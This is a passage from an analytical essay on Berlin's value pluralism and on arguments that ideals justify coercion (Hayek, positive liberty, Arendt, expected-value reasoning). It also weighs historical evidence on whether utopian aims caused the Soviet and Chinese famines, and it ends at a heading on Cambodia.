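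Anyone who accepts all three assumptions can infer that a perfect society is at least conceivable: the one people would build if they answered every question about how to live and combined the answers. They might be too weak or ignorant to build it, but the aim would make sense. In an earlier lecture, *The Decline of Utopian Ideas in the West* (1978), Berlin pointed out that most imagined utopias never change because the people in them have nothing left to want.

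Berlin doubted all three assumptions but attacked compatibility most forcefully, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on him. He said he got the idea from Machiavelli, who wanted a state like ancient Rome, with brave, gifted rulers who could seize opportunities and citizens who were proud of their state. Machiavelli saw that humble people who accept suffering and hope for heaven would not build such a state, and that ruthless men would trample on them. He said that nobody could combine the Christian virtues with the Roman ones, though he did not say the Christian virtues were bad.

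Berlin saw similar conflicts in many parts of life. He wrote that "total liberty for wolves is death to the lambs", meaning that if the strong may do whatever they like, the weak cannot live decently. In another of his examples, an artist may let his family sink into misery to create a masterpiece. In a short text reprinted in The Great Ideas (2022), Berlin adds that knowledge can conflict with happiness, since learning that one has an incurable disease makes no one happier or freer.

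Berlin calls a perfect society "conceptually incoherent", and not merely out of reach, because of what words like "justice" and "mercy" mean. If a judge lets off a sick thief, this is merciful only because the thief deserved a punishment, so the judge has given up some justice. A utopian may reply that justice and mercy would never conflict in a perfect society. Berlin answers that such a society would not have what people now call justice and mercy, so it could not fulfil the values they hold.

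The argument is convincing for justice and mercy, because mercy partly consists in not insisting on justice. It is weaker for liberty and equality. In a village where everyone has about the same talents and nobody wants to rule the rest, people might stay equal without anyone restraining them. So whether liberty and equality conflict depends on what people are like as well as on what the words mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly doubts that Berlin's claim about logic adds much to his observation that people's ends in fact conflict. But a designer usually has to plan for people with unequal talents, some of whom want to dominate, so the observation alone is a serious objection to utopian design.

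### Incompatible, incommensurable, incomparable

Philosophers use the words "incompatible", "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently to describe values that are hard to combine or rank. In *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, Ruth Chang (2013) distinguishes the three and notes that Berlin sometimes said "incommensurable" when he meant only that two values were incompatible.

Two values are incompatible if people cannot fully realize both. For example, a man who learns that his wife has been unfaithful gains knowledge but loses his happiness.

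Values are incommensurable if they share no common scale on which someone could measure and trade them. A ministry considering new factory safety rules can count the cost in pounds and estimate how many lives the rules will save, but if money and life are incommensurable, no number of pounds measures the value of a life. The idea comes from Greek mathematics. The Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers gives the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1. As Chang points out, the side and the diagonal both fit on the scale of real numbers, so values that seem to lack a common scale may have one that nobody has found yet.

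Two options are incomparable if neither is better, they are not equally good, and no other positive comparison holds between them. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, which may be incomparable in this sense. Options can be comparable even if they are incommensurable, meaning that no common unit measures both. For example, people can be sure that sending an innocent woman to prison for ten years is worse than missing a concert, even though they can't measure how much worse.

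Berlin needs more than the incompatibility of some goods to rule out an ideal society. A utilitarian who measures everything in happiness accepts that a country cannot spend the same money on a hospital and an opera house, but still thinks that an ideal society would spend it in whichever way brings the most happiness. If it builds the hospital, he may even regret going without the opera house. Barlow (2013), in *Value Monism and its Consequences*, takes this point about regret from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. If someone can play a friend either one song or that song and another, choosing both leaves nothing to regret. But when a greater pleasure excludes a different, smaller one, a person can sensibly regret missing the smaller one while knowing that she chose well.

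If some values are incompatible, no society can fully realize all of them, but one mixture may still be best. Berlin can rule out a best mixture only by denying that the values share a common scale.

### Four societies

Suppose only liberty and equality matter, and a researcher scores four societies from 0 to 10 on each. The last three columns give each society's total when liberty counts four times as much as equality, when the two count the same, and when equality counts four times as much.

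| Society | Liberty | Equality | Liberty 4:1 | Equal weights | Equality 4:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 3 | 39 | 12 | 21 |
| B | 7 | 7 | 35 | 14 | 35 |
| C | 6 | 6 | 30 | 12 | 30 |
| D | 3 | 9 | 21 | 12 | 39 |

No society has the top score on both values, so the best one depends on how many points of equality a point of liberty is worth. A is best if a point of liberty is worth more than two points of equality, D is best if it is worth less than half a point, and B is best in between.

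Monism about value is the view that all true values fit together in one system or reduce to one measure. A monist with a single measure can use it to fix the exchange rate between values. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* says, much of the hard work is over once the monist has identified the one ultimate value. A pluralist like Berlin thinks there is no fixed rate. He also rejects any rule that one value always comes first, under which A or D would be best without an exchange rate. So he cannot say in general that A, B or D is the best society.

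But he can say that C is worse than B, because it has less of both values. He does not need the numbers, as long as he can tell which society is freer and which is more equal. A pluralist can therefore support reform. If the government of C can turn it into B, everyone who cares about liberty and equality has a reason to support the change. Turning C into A would be more controversial, because it would mean giving up three points of equality for three of liberty.

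Clear cases, in which one society is better than another on every value, become rarer as the list of values grows. If scores on different values were independent, the chance that one of two societies would be ahead on every value would be 1 in 2 with two values and 1 in 512 with ten. Real scores are correlated, because a famine or a civil war makes nearly everything worse. This fits Berlin's advice that the first public duty is to avoid extremes of suffering.

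### Pluralism and relativism

Some readers, including the philosopher Leo Strauss and the historian Arnaldo Momigliano, thought Berlin's pluralism was really relativism. Berlin replied that a relativist treats values as tastes, so if one person likes coffee and another champagne, there is nothing more to discuss. A pluralist thinks there are many objective values, and that people from one culture can understand what is good about the values of another. A modern reader can see why Homer's warriors admired courage and honour without wanting to live as they did. Berlin thought such understanding had limits. He would not understand people who worshipped wood simply because it was wood.

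People can understand a way of life and still condemn it. Berlin allowed no compromise over slavery, ritual murder or the Nazi gas chambers. He suggested that societies could scarcely survive without a minimum of shared values, but this is a poor reason for condemning slavery, since Athens and Rome survived with slaves for centuries. He needs a claim about what is good for people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy finds in his work the claim that human nature makes some things good for everyone. It also finds a weaker claim, that a value is objective simply because people hold it, which might count a slave-owner's love of mastery as an objective value.

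The difference between relativism and pluralism matters for arguments about utopias because a relativist has no grounds to object to a blueprint that its supporters like. A pluralist can object to what Plato's philosophers do to families while still accepting that order and wisdom are real values.

### The best attainable mixture

A utopian can give up on perfection and ask only for the best achievable mixture of values. Berlin's own view seems close to this modest ideal. He wanted governments to balance competing claims, allowing some liberty and some equality, and to maintain what he called a "precarious equilibrium".

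In the example, people could choose B without an exchange rate. Suppose they agree that no decent society scores below 5 on either value. This excludes A and D, and B is better than C. But another society that scored 8 for liberty and 6 for equality would also pass the test, and neither it nor B would be better on both values. People would also disagree about where to set the minimum.

Berlin did not think such choices were arbitrary. In *Pluralism and Liberalism* (1994), he and the moral philosopher Bernard Williams answered a critic who had suggested that a pluralist must fall back on personal preference. They say that reason does not require justice to outweigh loyalty in every case, but that reasonable people can still discuss a particular case and agree. Someone who learns that a friend has added ten pounds to an expenses claim might reasonably keep quiet, but loyalty is not a good enough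 reason for silence if the friend has taken bribes to approve unsafe flats.

A country can choose in the same way. It has good reason to put liberty first if it has just got rid of a secret police, and to care more about equality if a few families own all the land. These judgements depend on circumstances, which a blueprint for every country has to leave out. Pluralism is therefore a stronger objection to a single ideal for all mankind than to an ideal for one country at one time. Berlin also doubted that any mixture would stay best for long, because children who have the freedom their grandparents longed for forget the old evils and face new ones that the solution has caused.

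The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* sets out the small improvement argument, which is meant to show that A and D need not be equally good just because neither is better. Suppose A gains one more independent newspaper and becomes slightly better. If A and D had been exactly equal, the improved A would now be better than D. But someone who could not decide between A and D would hardly think that one more newspaper made A better than D, so the two were not equal before.

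Some philosophers conclude that such options are incomparable. Chang thinks they may instead be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal. For example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo seems more creative than the other, but it would be odd to call them exactly equal. Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, from Michelangelo down to one who is clearly less creative than Mozart and therefore comparable with him. She thinks that one small difference in creativity cannot make two comparable artists incomparable, so everyone in the series, including Michelangelo, is comparable with Mozart.

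This assumption is open to doubt, because many small differences can add up to a large one. The economist and philosopher John Broome has a rival explanation, that it is vague which option is better, much as it can be vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald.

Both views have similar political implications. If A and D are on a par, neither choice is a mistake. If it is vague which society is better, nobody can prove the other side wrong. A designer may have good reasons for building D, but she cannot claim that everyone who prefers A is mistaken.

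### Do values conflict if people understand them properly?

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued at length in *Justice for Hedgehogs* (2011) that the main political values do not conflict. Berlin understood liberty as the absence of interference by other people, so for him even a law against murder takes away some liberty, although the loss is well justified. Dworkin thought a man forbidden to kill his critics has lost nothing he had a right to. He preferred to define liberty as the freedom to do as one likes with what is rightfully one's own, while respecting the rights of others. On that definition, a fair tax takes away no liberty, because the taxpayer had no right to keep the money.

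Barlow calls this kind of view "coherence perfectionism". In his example, someone defines liberty as the ability to choose one's own ends and then defines equality as everyone having that ability to the same degree. If a supposed value does not fit the rest, supporters of the view reinterpret it or conclude that it was not a genuine value.

Berlin objected that this hides real losses. Suppose a government floods a valley to supply a city with water, and pays the farmers fairly. Dworkin could say that the decision is just and violates nobody's liberty. Yet the farmers have lost the place where they grew up, and the officials should be sorry about that, whereas nobody needs to be sorry for a murderer who was stopped. Dworkin could answer that the farmers have lost something they loved but have not suffered an injustice, which seems right. But then he has shown only that liberty, equality and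 justice fit together, and a perfectly just society might still lack many other things worth having.

Barlow denies that people with such views must be careless about losses. A woman who thinks her idea of justice is correct may still doubt her own judgement, or think that justice requires her to respect people who disagree. This is a fair defence of how she might behave, but something may still be lost when she gets her way.

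Dworkin shows that Berlin cannot take his definition of liberty for granted. Ordinary language does not settle what liberty means, because people complain that a tax limits their freedom but rarely say this about the law against murder. Berlin had a political reason to keep the definition simple, since he feared that rulers would use grander ideas of freedom to excuse coercion.

### Would abundance end the conflicts?

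Many of Berlin's conflicts look like problems of scarcity. He says governments may have to curtail liberty to feed the hungry and shelter the homeless. They would rarely have to if food and houses cost almost nothing. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that if nature supplied everyone with all they wanted, nobody would have thought of making rules about property. Marx likewise expected that in a rich communist society people could take what they needed.

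In the example, greater wealth might make possible a society E that scores 9 on both values. E is at least as free and as equal as each of the other four societies, and it scores higher than each of them on at least one value. Everyone who cares about liberty and equality should therefore prefer it. Pluralism gives no reason to reject E or to think it impossible. Berlin's argument rules out total liberty alongside total equality, but it does not show how close to both a society could get.

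Some conflicts would remain. With enough wealth everyone can have a good house, but not everyone can have the best house in the street or the highest office in the country. The economist Fred Hirsch called such things positional goods. A person who wants to dominate others will also need restraining, however rich everyone is. Better medicine would spare many patients the choice between knowledge and happiness, but the man whose wife has been unfaithful would still face it.

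Justice and mercy are a harder case. If abundance ended crime, judges would have nobody to punish or forgive. Berlin could say that such a society had lost a virtue, but the loss seems small, since nobody would start a fire to give firefighters a chance to be brave.

A society can also avoid some conflicts by letting people live differently, as in Robert Nozick's framework of many communities. One person can be a monk and another a jazz drummer. But some things depend on the character of a whole society. Berlin took from the Italian philosopher Giambattista Vico the idea that only a cruel, warlike people could have created the *Iliad*. Later and gentler societies can read the poem, but if Vico was right, they cannot produce another like it. Most people would accept that loss, but having plenty of everything would not prevent it.

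### Does pluralism support liberalism?

As a liberal, Berlin thought a government should protect people's freedom to decide how to live, and he thought pluralism supported this view. When ultimate values conflict, people have to choose between them, and these choices largely determine what kind of life they have. If there is often more than one right answer, a government can't justify choosing for people by saying that they would otherwise choose wrongly.

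The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that pluralism does not imply that people should make these choices for themselves. A father could agree that neither law nor music is the better career and still choose one for his son. Berlin had to add that making such choices is part of being a person. He seems to have hesitated about how closely pluralism and liberalism were connected. He generally did not claim that liberalism followed logically from pluralism, although he sometimes came close.

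The Australian political theorist George Crowder told Ambrosi (2007), in *Berlin, liberalism in the face of diversity*, that liberalism ranks some values, such as individual liberty and toleration, above others, but pluralism seems to imply that no such general ranking exists. Crowder had earlier argued that a pluralist could always ask why she should not choose an illiberal society. Berlin and Williams replied in 1994 that anyone can ask this, including a liberal, and that Crowder had not shown why a pluralist should find it especially hard to answer. Liberty can be one value among others and still deserve priority in a particular dispute.

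In *Isaiah Berlin* (1995), the English philosopher John Gray accepted pluralism and concluded that liberals cannot claim that liberalism is right for everyone. A society with one shared religion may give its members a sense of belonging that a liberal society cannot. If belonging and liberty are incommensurable, liberals cannot prove that this society should become more like theirs. If the second score in the four-society example measured belonging instead of equality, Gray would see no general reason for the people of D to prefer B.

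Gray argues well against the view that liberal institutions are best in all circumstances. But his argument can be used to defend fewer illiberal governments than it may seem. A government that jails heretics may also be corrupt and keep its people poor. It then resembles C more than D, because a reform could make it better in some ways and worse in none. It also matters who enjoys the belonging, since the heretics presumably do not.

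Crowder later changed his mind and argued that pluralism does support liberalism, though more recently he has limited this claim to modern conditions. In *Value Pluralism and Communitarianism*, he says that pluralists should recognize community as a real value but be willing to question traditions, and that pluralism supports personal autonomy. If no formula can rank the values for a person, she needs to be able to weigh them herself, and a tradition that ranks them in advance may have left out something important.

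The American political theorist William Galston based his argument on diversity instead. In *Liberal Pluralism* (2002), he argued that if there are many worthwhile ways to live, a government needs a strong reason to forbid any of them. He concluded that it should tolerate groups that place little value on autonomy, provided their members are free to leave.

These two defences of liberalism can lead to different policies. In 1972 the United States Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen. Galston's argument favours the parents, because more schooling could weaken a way of life that many people value. Crowder's favours more schooling, because a child who knows only one way of life is poorly placed to judge it. Galston's own condition may not be met here either, since a young woman who left school at fourteen and knows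 hardly anyone outside the community may find it hard to leave.

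## How can an ideal come to justify coercion?

Few people who force others to serve an ideal think of themselves as tyrants. Popper thought they come to use force because a long plan works only if its aim stays fixed. Hayek and Berlin described other ways good intentions can lead to coercion, and a simple calculation about future generations can also lead there.

### Hayek's road from planning to dictatorship

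Suppose the citizens of a democracy vote for the state to own every farm, factory and mine and to run them by a single plan. Someone then has to decide whether the next thousand tonnes of steel should go into cookers, bicycles or pianos. In *The Road to Serfdom*, Hayek (1944) points out that phrases like "the general welfare" do not settle this. The planners would need a ranking of every need of every person, which he calls a complete ethical code. No such code exists, because people who spend their own money have never had to agree on whether bicycles matter more than pianos. Hayek compares the citizens to a group who commit to travelling together before agreeing where to go.

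A parliament will struggle to agree on an economic plan. Suppose it has three parties of equal size, which want to put farming, heavy industry and housing first. Each party wants its own plan but would rather have none than accept either of the others. Although every member wants a plan, each proposal would be voted down two to one. Voting clause by clause would not help, since the members might approve the tractors and reject the steel needed to build them. Hayek expects the public to lose patience and ask for experts to take over.

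A general can run a campaign without consulting parliament on every move because his only aim is to win. An economic planner, however, has to choose between aims, and often only the experts know enough to see which aims conflict. The experts therefore impose their own ranking of those aims. Parliament may still reject the whole plan, but no majority can agree on another.

Hayek argues that central economic planning would affect more than the economic side of life, because people need material means for almost everything they do. Officials who control foreign currency can decide who travels abroad and who reads foreign books. If they also fix the pay of shop assistants and select candidates by a test, an applicant who fails the test can no longer get hired by accepting a lower wage.

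The last step concerns who ends up with this power. According to *Hayek on Socialism and on the Welfare State* (Caldwell, 2010), decent people dislike making decisions that may harm millions, while bad people have no such qualms. An impatient public is also drawn to a leader who seems able to get things done. Hayek added that people unite more easily in hatred of an enemy than behind a positive aim. Popper also thought that people readily agree about evils, but he saw this as a reason for hope.

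Some of these steps are stronger than others. It is hard to see how a government could plan all production without imposing a ranking on people who disagree with it. But a deadlocked parliament could give up the plan, so Hayek has to assume that people keep demanding a plan even after they find they cannot agree on one.

Many of the socialists Hayek was answering thought private firms were the greater danger to democracy. According to Benzecry, Jensen and Smith, in *The Socialists Hypotheses and the Road to Serfdom*, they expected industry under capitalism to become concentrated in a few hands, and wanted public ownership partly to protect democracy from this concentration. Hayek replied that a state running the whole economy would be the most powerful monopolist conceivable. That is a good reason not to hand everything to the state, but it does not show that private monopolies are harmless.

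### Did Hayek think it was inevitable?

Hayek wrote that a democracy dominated by a collectivist creed would "inevitably destroy itself". In his textbook *Economics*, the American economist Paul Samuelson attributed to Hayek the much broader claim that each step towards the welfare state must end in totalitarianism. Hayek wrote to Samuelson in 1980 to complain, according to Farrant and McPhail's *Hayek, Samuelson, and the logic of the mixed economy* (2009). Their later article, *No good deed goes unpunished* (2010), concludes that both men understood the thesis to be that a government that kept intervening would eventually arrive at command planning. On this reading, Hayek thought full planning and democracy could not coexist for long, but he described the move towards full planning as a tendency that people could still resist.

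The usual reply is that western Europe built welfare states and stayed free. Samuelson remarked in 1964 that Scandinavia seemed freer than America and that the predicted loss of liberty had not yet happened. Caldwell answers that Hayek's target in 1944 was state ownership of the means of production, which these countries never fully adopted. That distinction is consistent with Hayek's argument. To set up a pension, a parliament has to agree on an amount of money, but it doesn't have to rank bicycles against pianos, because the pensioners decide for themselves what to buy.

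Hayek later extended his warning to the welfare state. In a passage quoted in Crooked Timber's *Hayek and the Welfare State, Yet Again* (2012), he grants that six years of socialist government in England had produced nothing like a totalitarian state. But he says critics who cite this have missed one of his main points, that extensive state control changes people's character, which might take a generation or two. The National Interest's *Hayek's Slippery Slope* notes that by 1976 he took socialism to mean chiefly redistribution through taxes and the welfare state. He still expected it to lead to much the same outcome, but more slowly.

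This later warning has held up badly. More than two generations after the war, Swedes still change their governments at elections. A defender of Hayek might say that their love of liberty has protected them, but Crooked Timber objects that this contradicts Hayek's own argument, since he expected state control to weaken such attitudes. Caldwell is more sympathetic and thinks the question is still open. He also points out that no democracy has ever voted for complete state ownership, so there has been no direct test of the 1944 argument.

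### Berlin and the "real self"

Hayek's planners know that they are overruling people, but Berlin was interested in rulers who believe that the people they coerce are free. His 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty* defines negative liberty as the area within which a person can act without interference from others. Positive liberty is being one's own master, so it depends on who is in control, not on how much they control. A kindly despot may leave his subjects a great deal of negative liberty but no say in government, while a democracy can give everyone a say and still forbid most of what they want to do.

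Berlin thought that positive liberty was a real value but that people had turned it, step by step, into an excuse for tyranny. For example, a man who drinks too much may say that his craving rules him. He will naturally distinguish a higher self, which wants to stop, from a lower self, which wants another glass. He may come to think of the higher self as his real self, and of its wishes as the ones he would have if he thought clearly. His doctor may even know better than he does what those wishes would be.

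Suppose a ruler claims that any rational person would want to serve the nation, and that a man's real self has therefore already chosen to serve it. By this reasoning, if the police drag him to a work camp, they are only helping him do what he really wants, so he is free even while he struggles.

An ideal can seem to justify coercion when what a person would choose if he were wiser is treated as what he has actually chosen. This is a mistake, which Berlin calls a "monstrous impersonation". A woman might have bought a house if she had known that a railway station would open next door, but nobody can charge her for it, because she didn't buy it.

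Berlin accepted some coercion for a person's own good. He thought it right to make children go to school, and he agreed that a person may sometimes benefit from being forced. Officials who admit that they are using force have to show that the benefit is worth the loss of liberty, but those who believe in the real self think there is no loss to justify.

The mistake does more damage when people also assume that all rational aims are compatible. A lawmaker can then conclude from his own reasoning that every rational citizen agrees with him. He can dismiss anyone who objects as irrational and treat the objection itself as a reason for coercion. Value pluralism blocks this inference, because two people can both be rational and still want different things.

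Berlin acknowledges that negative liberty can be misused in the same way. If only the real self has a right to be left alone, an official can lock up the drinker and claim not to have interfered with that self. Berlin thought positive liberty had been easier to misuse in this way, because the idea of self-mastery already divides a person into a master and something to be mastered. He offered this as a historical observation and did not claim that it followed from the definitions.

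### Talmon and Arendt

The Israeli historian Jacob Talmon found a similar idea in democratic thought in *The Origins of Totalitarian Democracy* (1955). He argued that liberal democracy and what he called totalitarian democracy grew from the same eighteenth-century premises. Liberals came to treat politics as trial and error, while totalitarian democrats believed in one true social order that everyone would want once freed from bad institutions. Totalitarian democrats could appeal to Rousseau's general will, which aims at the common good and may differ from what people happen to want. A small group can claim to know this will and to be acting democratically when it overrules the majority. Rousseau would hardly have approved, since he wanted citizens to make their laws in person, so Talmon's argument is better as an account of how people can misuse the idea than as a reading of Rousseau.

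Hannah Arendt, a political theorist who had fled Nazi Germany, thought the danger lay in a way of reasoning. In *Ideology and Terror*, she defines an ideology as "the logic of an idea". Its followers start from one premise, for example that history is a struggle between classes, deduce everything else from it, and let nothing outside the argument, including experience, correct them. They feel bound to accept whatever follows, even murder, where a sensible person would conclude that something was wrong with the premise. Arendt uses this to explain why some loyal communists confessed to crimes they had not committed. They had always believed that the Party was right, so refusing to confess would have contradicted everything they had lived for.

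### The arithmetic of an everlasting good

The number of people still to be born can also lead someone to sacrifice the living. Suppose a project has a 1 per cent chance of bringing one unit of benefit to each of a billion people in each of 1,000 generations. Its expected benefit, which is the total benefit multiplied by its probability, is 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × 1,000, or 10 billion units. Now suppose the project also requires sending ten million people to labour camps, which harms each of them by 100 units. The total harm is 1 billion units, only a tenth of the expected benefit. If the benefit lasted for ever, it would outweigh any finite harm.

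Berlin lists the happiness of future generations among the ideals for which people have slaughtered individuals. Critics have since made a similar charge against longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority.

Someone can accept all these numbers and still refuse to use coercion, because people have rights that limit what anyone may do to them for a good end. Berlin wanted frontiers that not even a parliament could lawfully cross, such as a ban on punishing people without trial. But these rights block the argument only if they are close to absolute. Many philosophers think a right can be overridden when enough is at stake, and 10 billion units would probably be enough. Those who hold this view also need to question the numbers.

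The 1 per cent chance of success is the most doubtful figure. An insurer can estimate the chance of a fire from the records of thousands of houses, but nobody has records of thousands of attempts to perfect a society. The estimate usually comes from people who want the project to go ahead and who may owe their positions to it. In this example the camps would break even at a chance of 1 in 1,000, and no evidence would let anyone distinguish 1 in 100 from 1 in 10,000.

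The project might also do lasting harm. Suppose there is a 1.1 per cent chance that it will instead make every one of those generations worse off by the same amount, perhaps under a tyranny that nobody can remove. The expected result is then a loss of 1 billion units, not counting the harm done in the camps.

There may also be a milder way to reach the same future. Suppose persuasion has the same 1 per cent chance of success but takes ten generations longer. The delay reduces the expected benefit by 0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × 10, or 100 million units, which is a tenth of the harm done by the camps. The loss would be the same if the good future lasted a million generations instead of a thousand, so the length of that future is no reason to hurry. An opportunity that will soon disappear would be a reason, but people who want to use force have an obvious motive for saying that time is short.

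Finally, followers of other ideals can make the same calculation. If a communist party and a religious movement each claim a 1 per cent chance of an everlasting good, each can justify sacrificing the other's members. The calculation gives a bystander no reason to prefer one to the other. Both groups would probably be safer under a rule that forbade anyone to make such sacrifices.

Future people still matter. A government can tax people moderately to protect the soil or to store vaccines without violating anyone's basic rights, and voters can reverse the policy if it turns out to be useless.

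### Which of these dangers require a blueprint?

Hayek's argument applies to any government that tries to direct all production under a comprehensive plan, even one with no utopian hopes. Talmon's argument comes closest to requiring a blueprint for an ideal society, because the totalitarian democrats he describes must believe in one true social order.

The other arguments can be used to justify coercion for almost any aim that people hold with enough certainty. Berlin found the "real self" argument among Victorian schoolmasters and colonial administrators, most of whom had not designed a perfect society. Arendt thought totalitarian movements had no final state to reach, because they would always need new enemies to eliminate. The argument from expected value may even be more persuasive without a blueprint, since a detailed plan gives critics something to check.

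The same multiplication can justify coercion to prevent evils. Someone can claim a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand generations from misery, so Popper's advice to fight concrete evils offers little protection against this reasoning. His advice to listen to complaints is more useful, because a ruler who treats objections as evidence that he may be wrong cannot also treat them as proof that the objectors are irrational.

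## Did utopian ideas cause the mass killings of the twentieth century?

The charge that utopian ideas caused mass killing needs historical evidence, because an argument that could justify coercion may still have caused very little of it. The evidence would have to show that without the utopian aim, the killing would not have happened or would have been much smaller. Showing that the killers had utopian beliefs is not enough, because they might have killed as many people for some other reason. Peaceful utopians don't disprove the charge either, because a belief can cause killing in some cases without doing so in most, just as drunk driving causes accidents even though most drunk drivers get home safely.

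In *Ideology and Mass Killing*, the political scientist Jonathan Leader Maynard (2022) defines mass killings as large, coordinated campaigns of lethal violence that systematically target civilians. He cites estimates that they have killed between 80 and 200 million people since 1900. Famines fit this definition badly, because the policies that starved many people under Stalin and Mao may not have been meant to kill them. But one can still ask whether those people would have lived without their rulers' utopian aims.

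### Historians who blame utopia

The English historian Norman Cohn looked for the origins of modern terror in the Middle Ages. In *The Pursuit of the Millennium* (1957), he described movements that expected a last battle against evil and then a perfect age on earth. In one of them, radical Anabaptists took over the German city of Münster in 1534, expelled people who refused to be baptised again, abolished private ownership of money and executed opponents. Cohn thought the Nazis and the communists had a similar fantasy, in which a chosen group ends human suffering by destroying a corrupt enemy. But he also found that such movements attracted uprooted, frightened people in times of plague, famine or rapid change. Those conditions might have led to violence even without the prophecy.

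John Gray made a broader claim. According to his publisher's summary of *Black Mass*, the myth of an achievable utopia is to blame for the murder of tens of millions of people in the last century alone. Resurgence's *End Time* reports that Gray traces totalitarian ideologies to medieval beliefs about the end of the world, and finds visions of heaven on earth among Nazis, Maoists, radical Islamists and American free-marketeers. A belief that all these groups share cannot explain why only some of them killed millions.

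In *A Century of Genocide*, Weitz (2003) compared four regimes: Stalin's Soviet Union, Nazi Germany, Cambodia under Pol Pot and the Serb nationalists in Bosnia. He argued that each tried to create a uniform society by removing whole groups of people. He also gave war a large part in the killings, since the First World War had taught governments to mobilise everyone and to think of enemies as races. The comparison helps show how these regimes worked. But Weitz cannot show how much utopian aims raise the risk of mass killing, because he left out utopian governments that killed nobody.

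*The Black Book of Communism* (1997) is best known for its count of the victims of communist regimes. Its editor, the French historian Stéphane Courtois, wrote that these regimes had committed crimes involving about 100 million people, compared with about 25 million under the Nazis, according to Times Higher Education's *Red, the colour of stars and blood*. The blog article *The Black Book of Communism* (2020) puts the total in his introduction at just over 94 million, including deaths from famine and war. Two contributors to the book, Jean-Louis Margolin and Nicolas Werth, accused him of being obsessed with reaching 100 million, as The National Interest's *The Arithmetic of Atrocity* reports. The figure has remained in use despite the dispute, and Jacobin's *The Black Book of Communism Is a Shoddy Work of History* (2025) found it on the website of a memorial foundation in Washington.

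Estimates of the death toll from China's famine alone differ by more than 28 million, so nobody can defend a precise total. Even an exact total would not show what caused the deaths. The regimes in the book shared a doctrine, but they were also one-party dictatorships, and many had come to power through war.

### The Soviet famine of 1932–33

In 1929 Stalin's government began forcing peasants to give up their land and animals and join collective farms. Famine broke out three years later. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites an estimate by the historians R. W. Davies and Stephen Wheatcroft of up to 6.5 million deaths. Some other estimates exceed 8 million. Most estimates put Ukraine's share at 3 to 4 million, and more than a million people died in Kazakhstan.

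Doctrine strongly influenced the choice of policy. The Bolsheviks thought that private farming would keep producing capitalists and that large mechanised farms would be socialist and more efficient. They treated better-off peasants as a class enemy and deported well over a million of them. A nationalist dictator might also have seized grain to pay for factories and weapons, but he would have had less reason to abolish the private farm.

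But the doctrine does not explain why this happened in 1929. The party had wanted communism throughout the 1920s but had let peasants farm for themselves and sell their crops. Nikolai Bukharin, one of the party's leaders, wanted to continue that policy, but Stalin defeated him. There was no war on Soviet soil, though fear of one helped Stalin argue for rapid industrialisation.

The Soviet government probably increased the number of deaths by suppressing information. It had accepted American food during the famine of 1921, but in 1933 it denied that there was a famine, continued to export grain and stopped peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food. Historians still disagree about whether Stalin meant to starve Ukrainians as a nation. If he did, the wish to crush Ukrainian resistance was a further cause, and he could have had that wish without any plan for an ideal society.

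### China's Great Leap Forward

Mao Zedong launched the Great Leap Forward in 1958 to industrialise China and bring it closer to communism within a few years. Officials merged farms into huge communes, moved workers from the fields to steelmaking and made peasants eat in communal kitchens. From 1959 to 1961, somewhere between 16.5 and 45 million people died.

Using data from 19 provinces, Meng and colleagues calculated that the countryside still had about 2,300 calories per person per day after the state took its share of the 1959 harvest. They estimated that about 800, averaged over adults, children and the elderly, would have been enough to prevent mass death. So the countryside as a whole had enough food, and some places must have had far less than others. Surprisingly, death rates were higher in the provinces that grew more food per person, but only in the famine years.

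They think the explanation is the way the state collected grain. It set each region's quota in advance from old harvest figures, took a larger share from productive regions, and did not adjust the quota when the harvest failed. They illustrate this with two farming regions and a city, each of which needs 100 tons of food. In four years out of five, region A grows 250 tons and region B grows 170. In the fifth year, both harvests are 20% smaller. The planner bases the quotas on the average harvest so that everyone has the same amount on average.

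| Place | Average harvest (tons) | State takes | Bad harvest | Left to eat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | 240 | 106 | 200 | 94 |
| Region B | 163 | 29 | 136 | 107 |
| City | 0 | (receives 134) | 0 | 134 |

Even in a bad year the country grows 336 tons and needs only 300. But people in region A, which grows the most, do not have enough to eat.

Chinese officials were known to exaggerate harvests, so the economists did not rely on official figures. They estimated harvests from weather, soil, land area and population. They also used the 1990 census to count survivors from each birth year in 511 counties. Among people born in the famine years, they found fewer survivors where natural conditions were good for growing grain. To measure the effect of the quotas, they estimated the harvest that planners would have expected from two-year-old figures and compared it with the actual harvest. More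 people died where the expected harvest was larger than the actual one. They concluded that the rigid quotas explain 32 to 43 per cent of the famine deaths, but called this a rough calculation.

This study may understate the importance of doctrine. Meng and colleagues found that differences in zeal for the Great Leap, such as how many people ate in communal kitchens, explained little of the difference in death rates between provinces. But a policy the central government imposed on every province could have killed millions without appearing in such a comparison. The state's monopoly on grain was itself part of the doctrine. The state had banned private trade and private stores, so a village that lost its harvest could not buy food elsewhere.

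Yet the same system operated in years without famine. China kept its quotas after 1961 but took much less grain. The state's share of the harvest fell from almost 30 per cent in 1960 to about 10 per cent by 1965. In 1957 Mao had warned officials not to repeat Stalin's mistake of taking too much grain.

Politics made it harder to correct the mistake. A purge in 1957 had sent many statisticians to re-education. Mao cut the meetings of the party's top committee from two a week to six a year. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, raised the danger of famine at a party conference. Mao had him dismissed, and the government collected that autumn's grain despite his warning. It did not begin a systematic response until the summer of 1960, after a large proportion of the victims had died.

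The Chinese government would probably not have taken so many workers from the fields or closed every private source of food if it had not been trying to reach communism quickly. But a government with that aim could have stopped these policies much sooner. Amartya Sen has argued that no working democracy with a free press has had a major famine, because newspapers report hunger and voters punish governments that ignore it.

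### Cambodia under the Khmer Rouge

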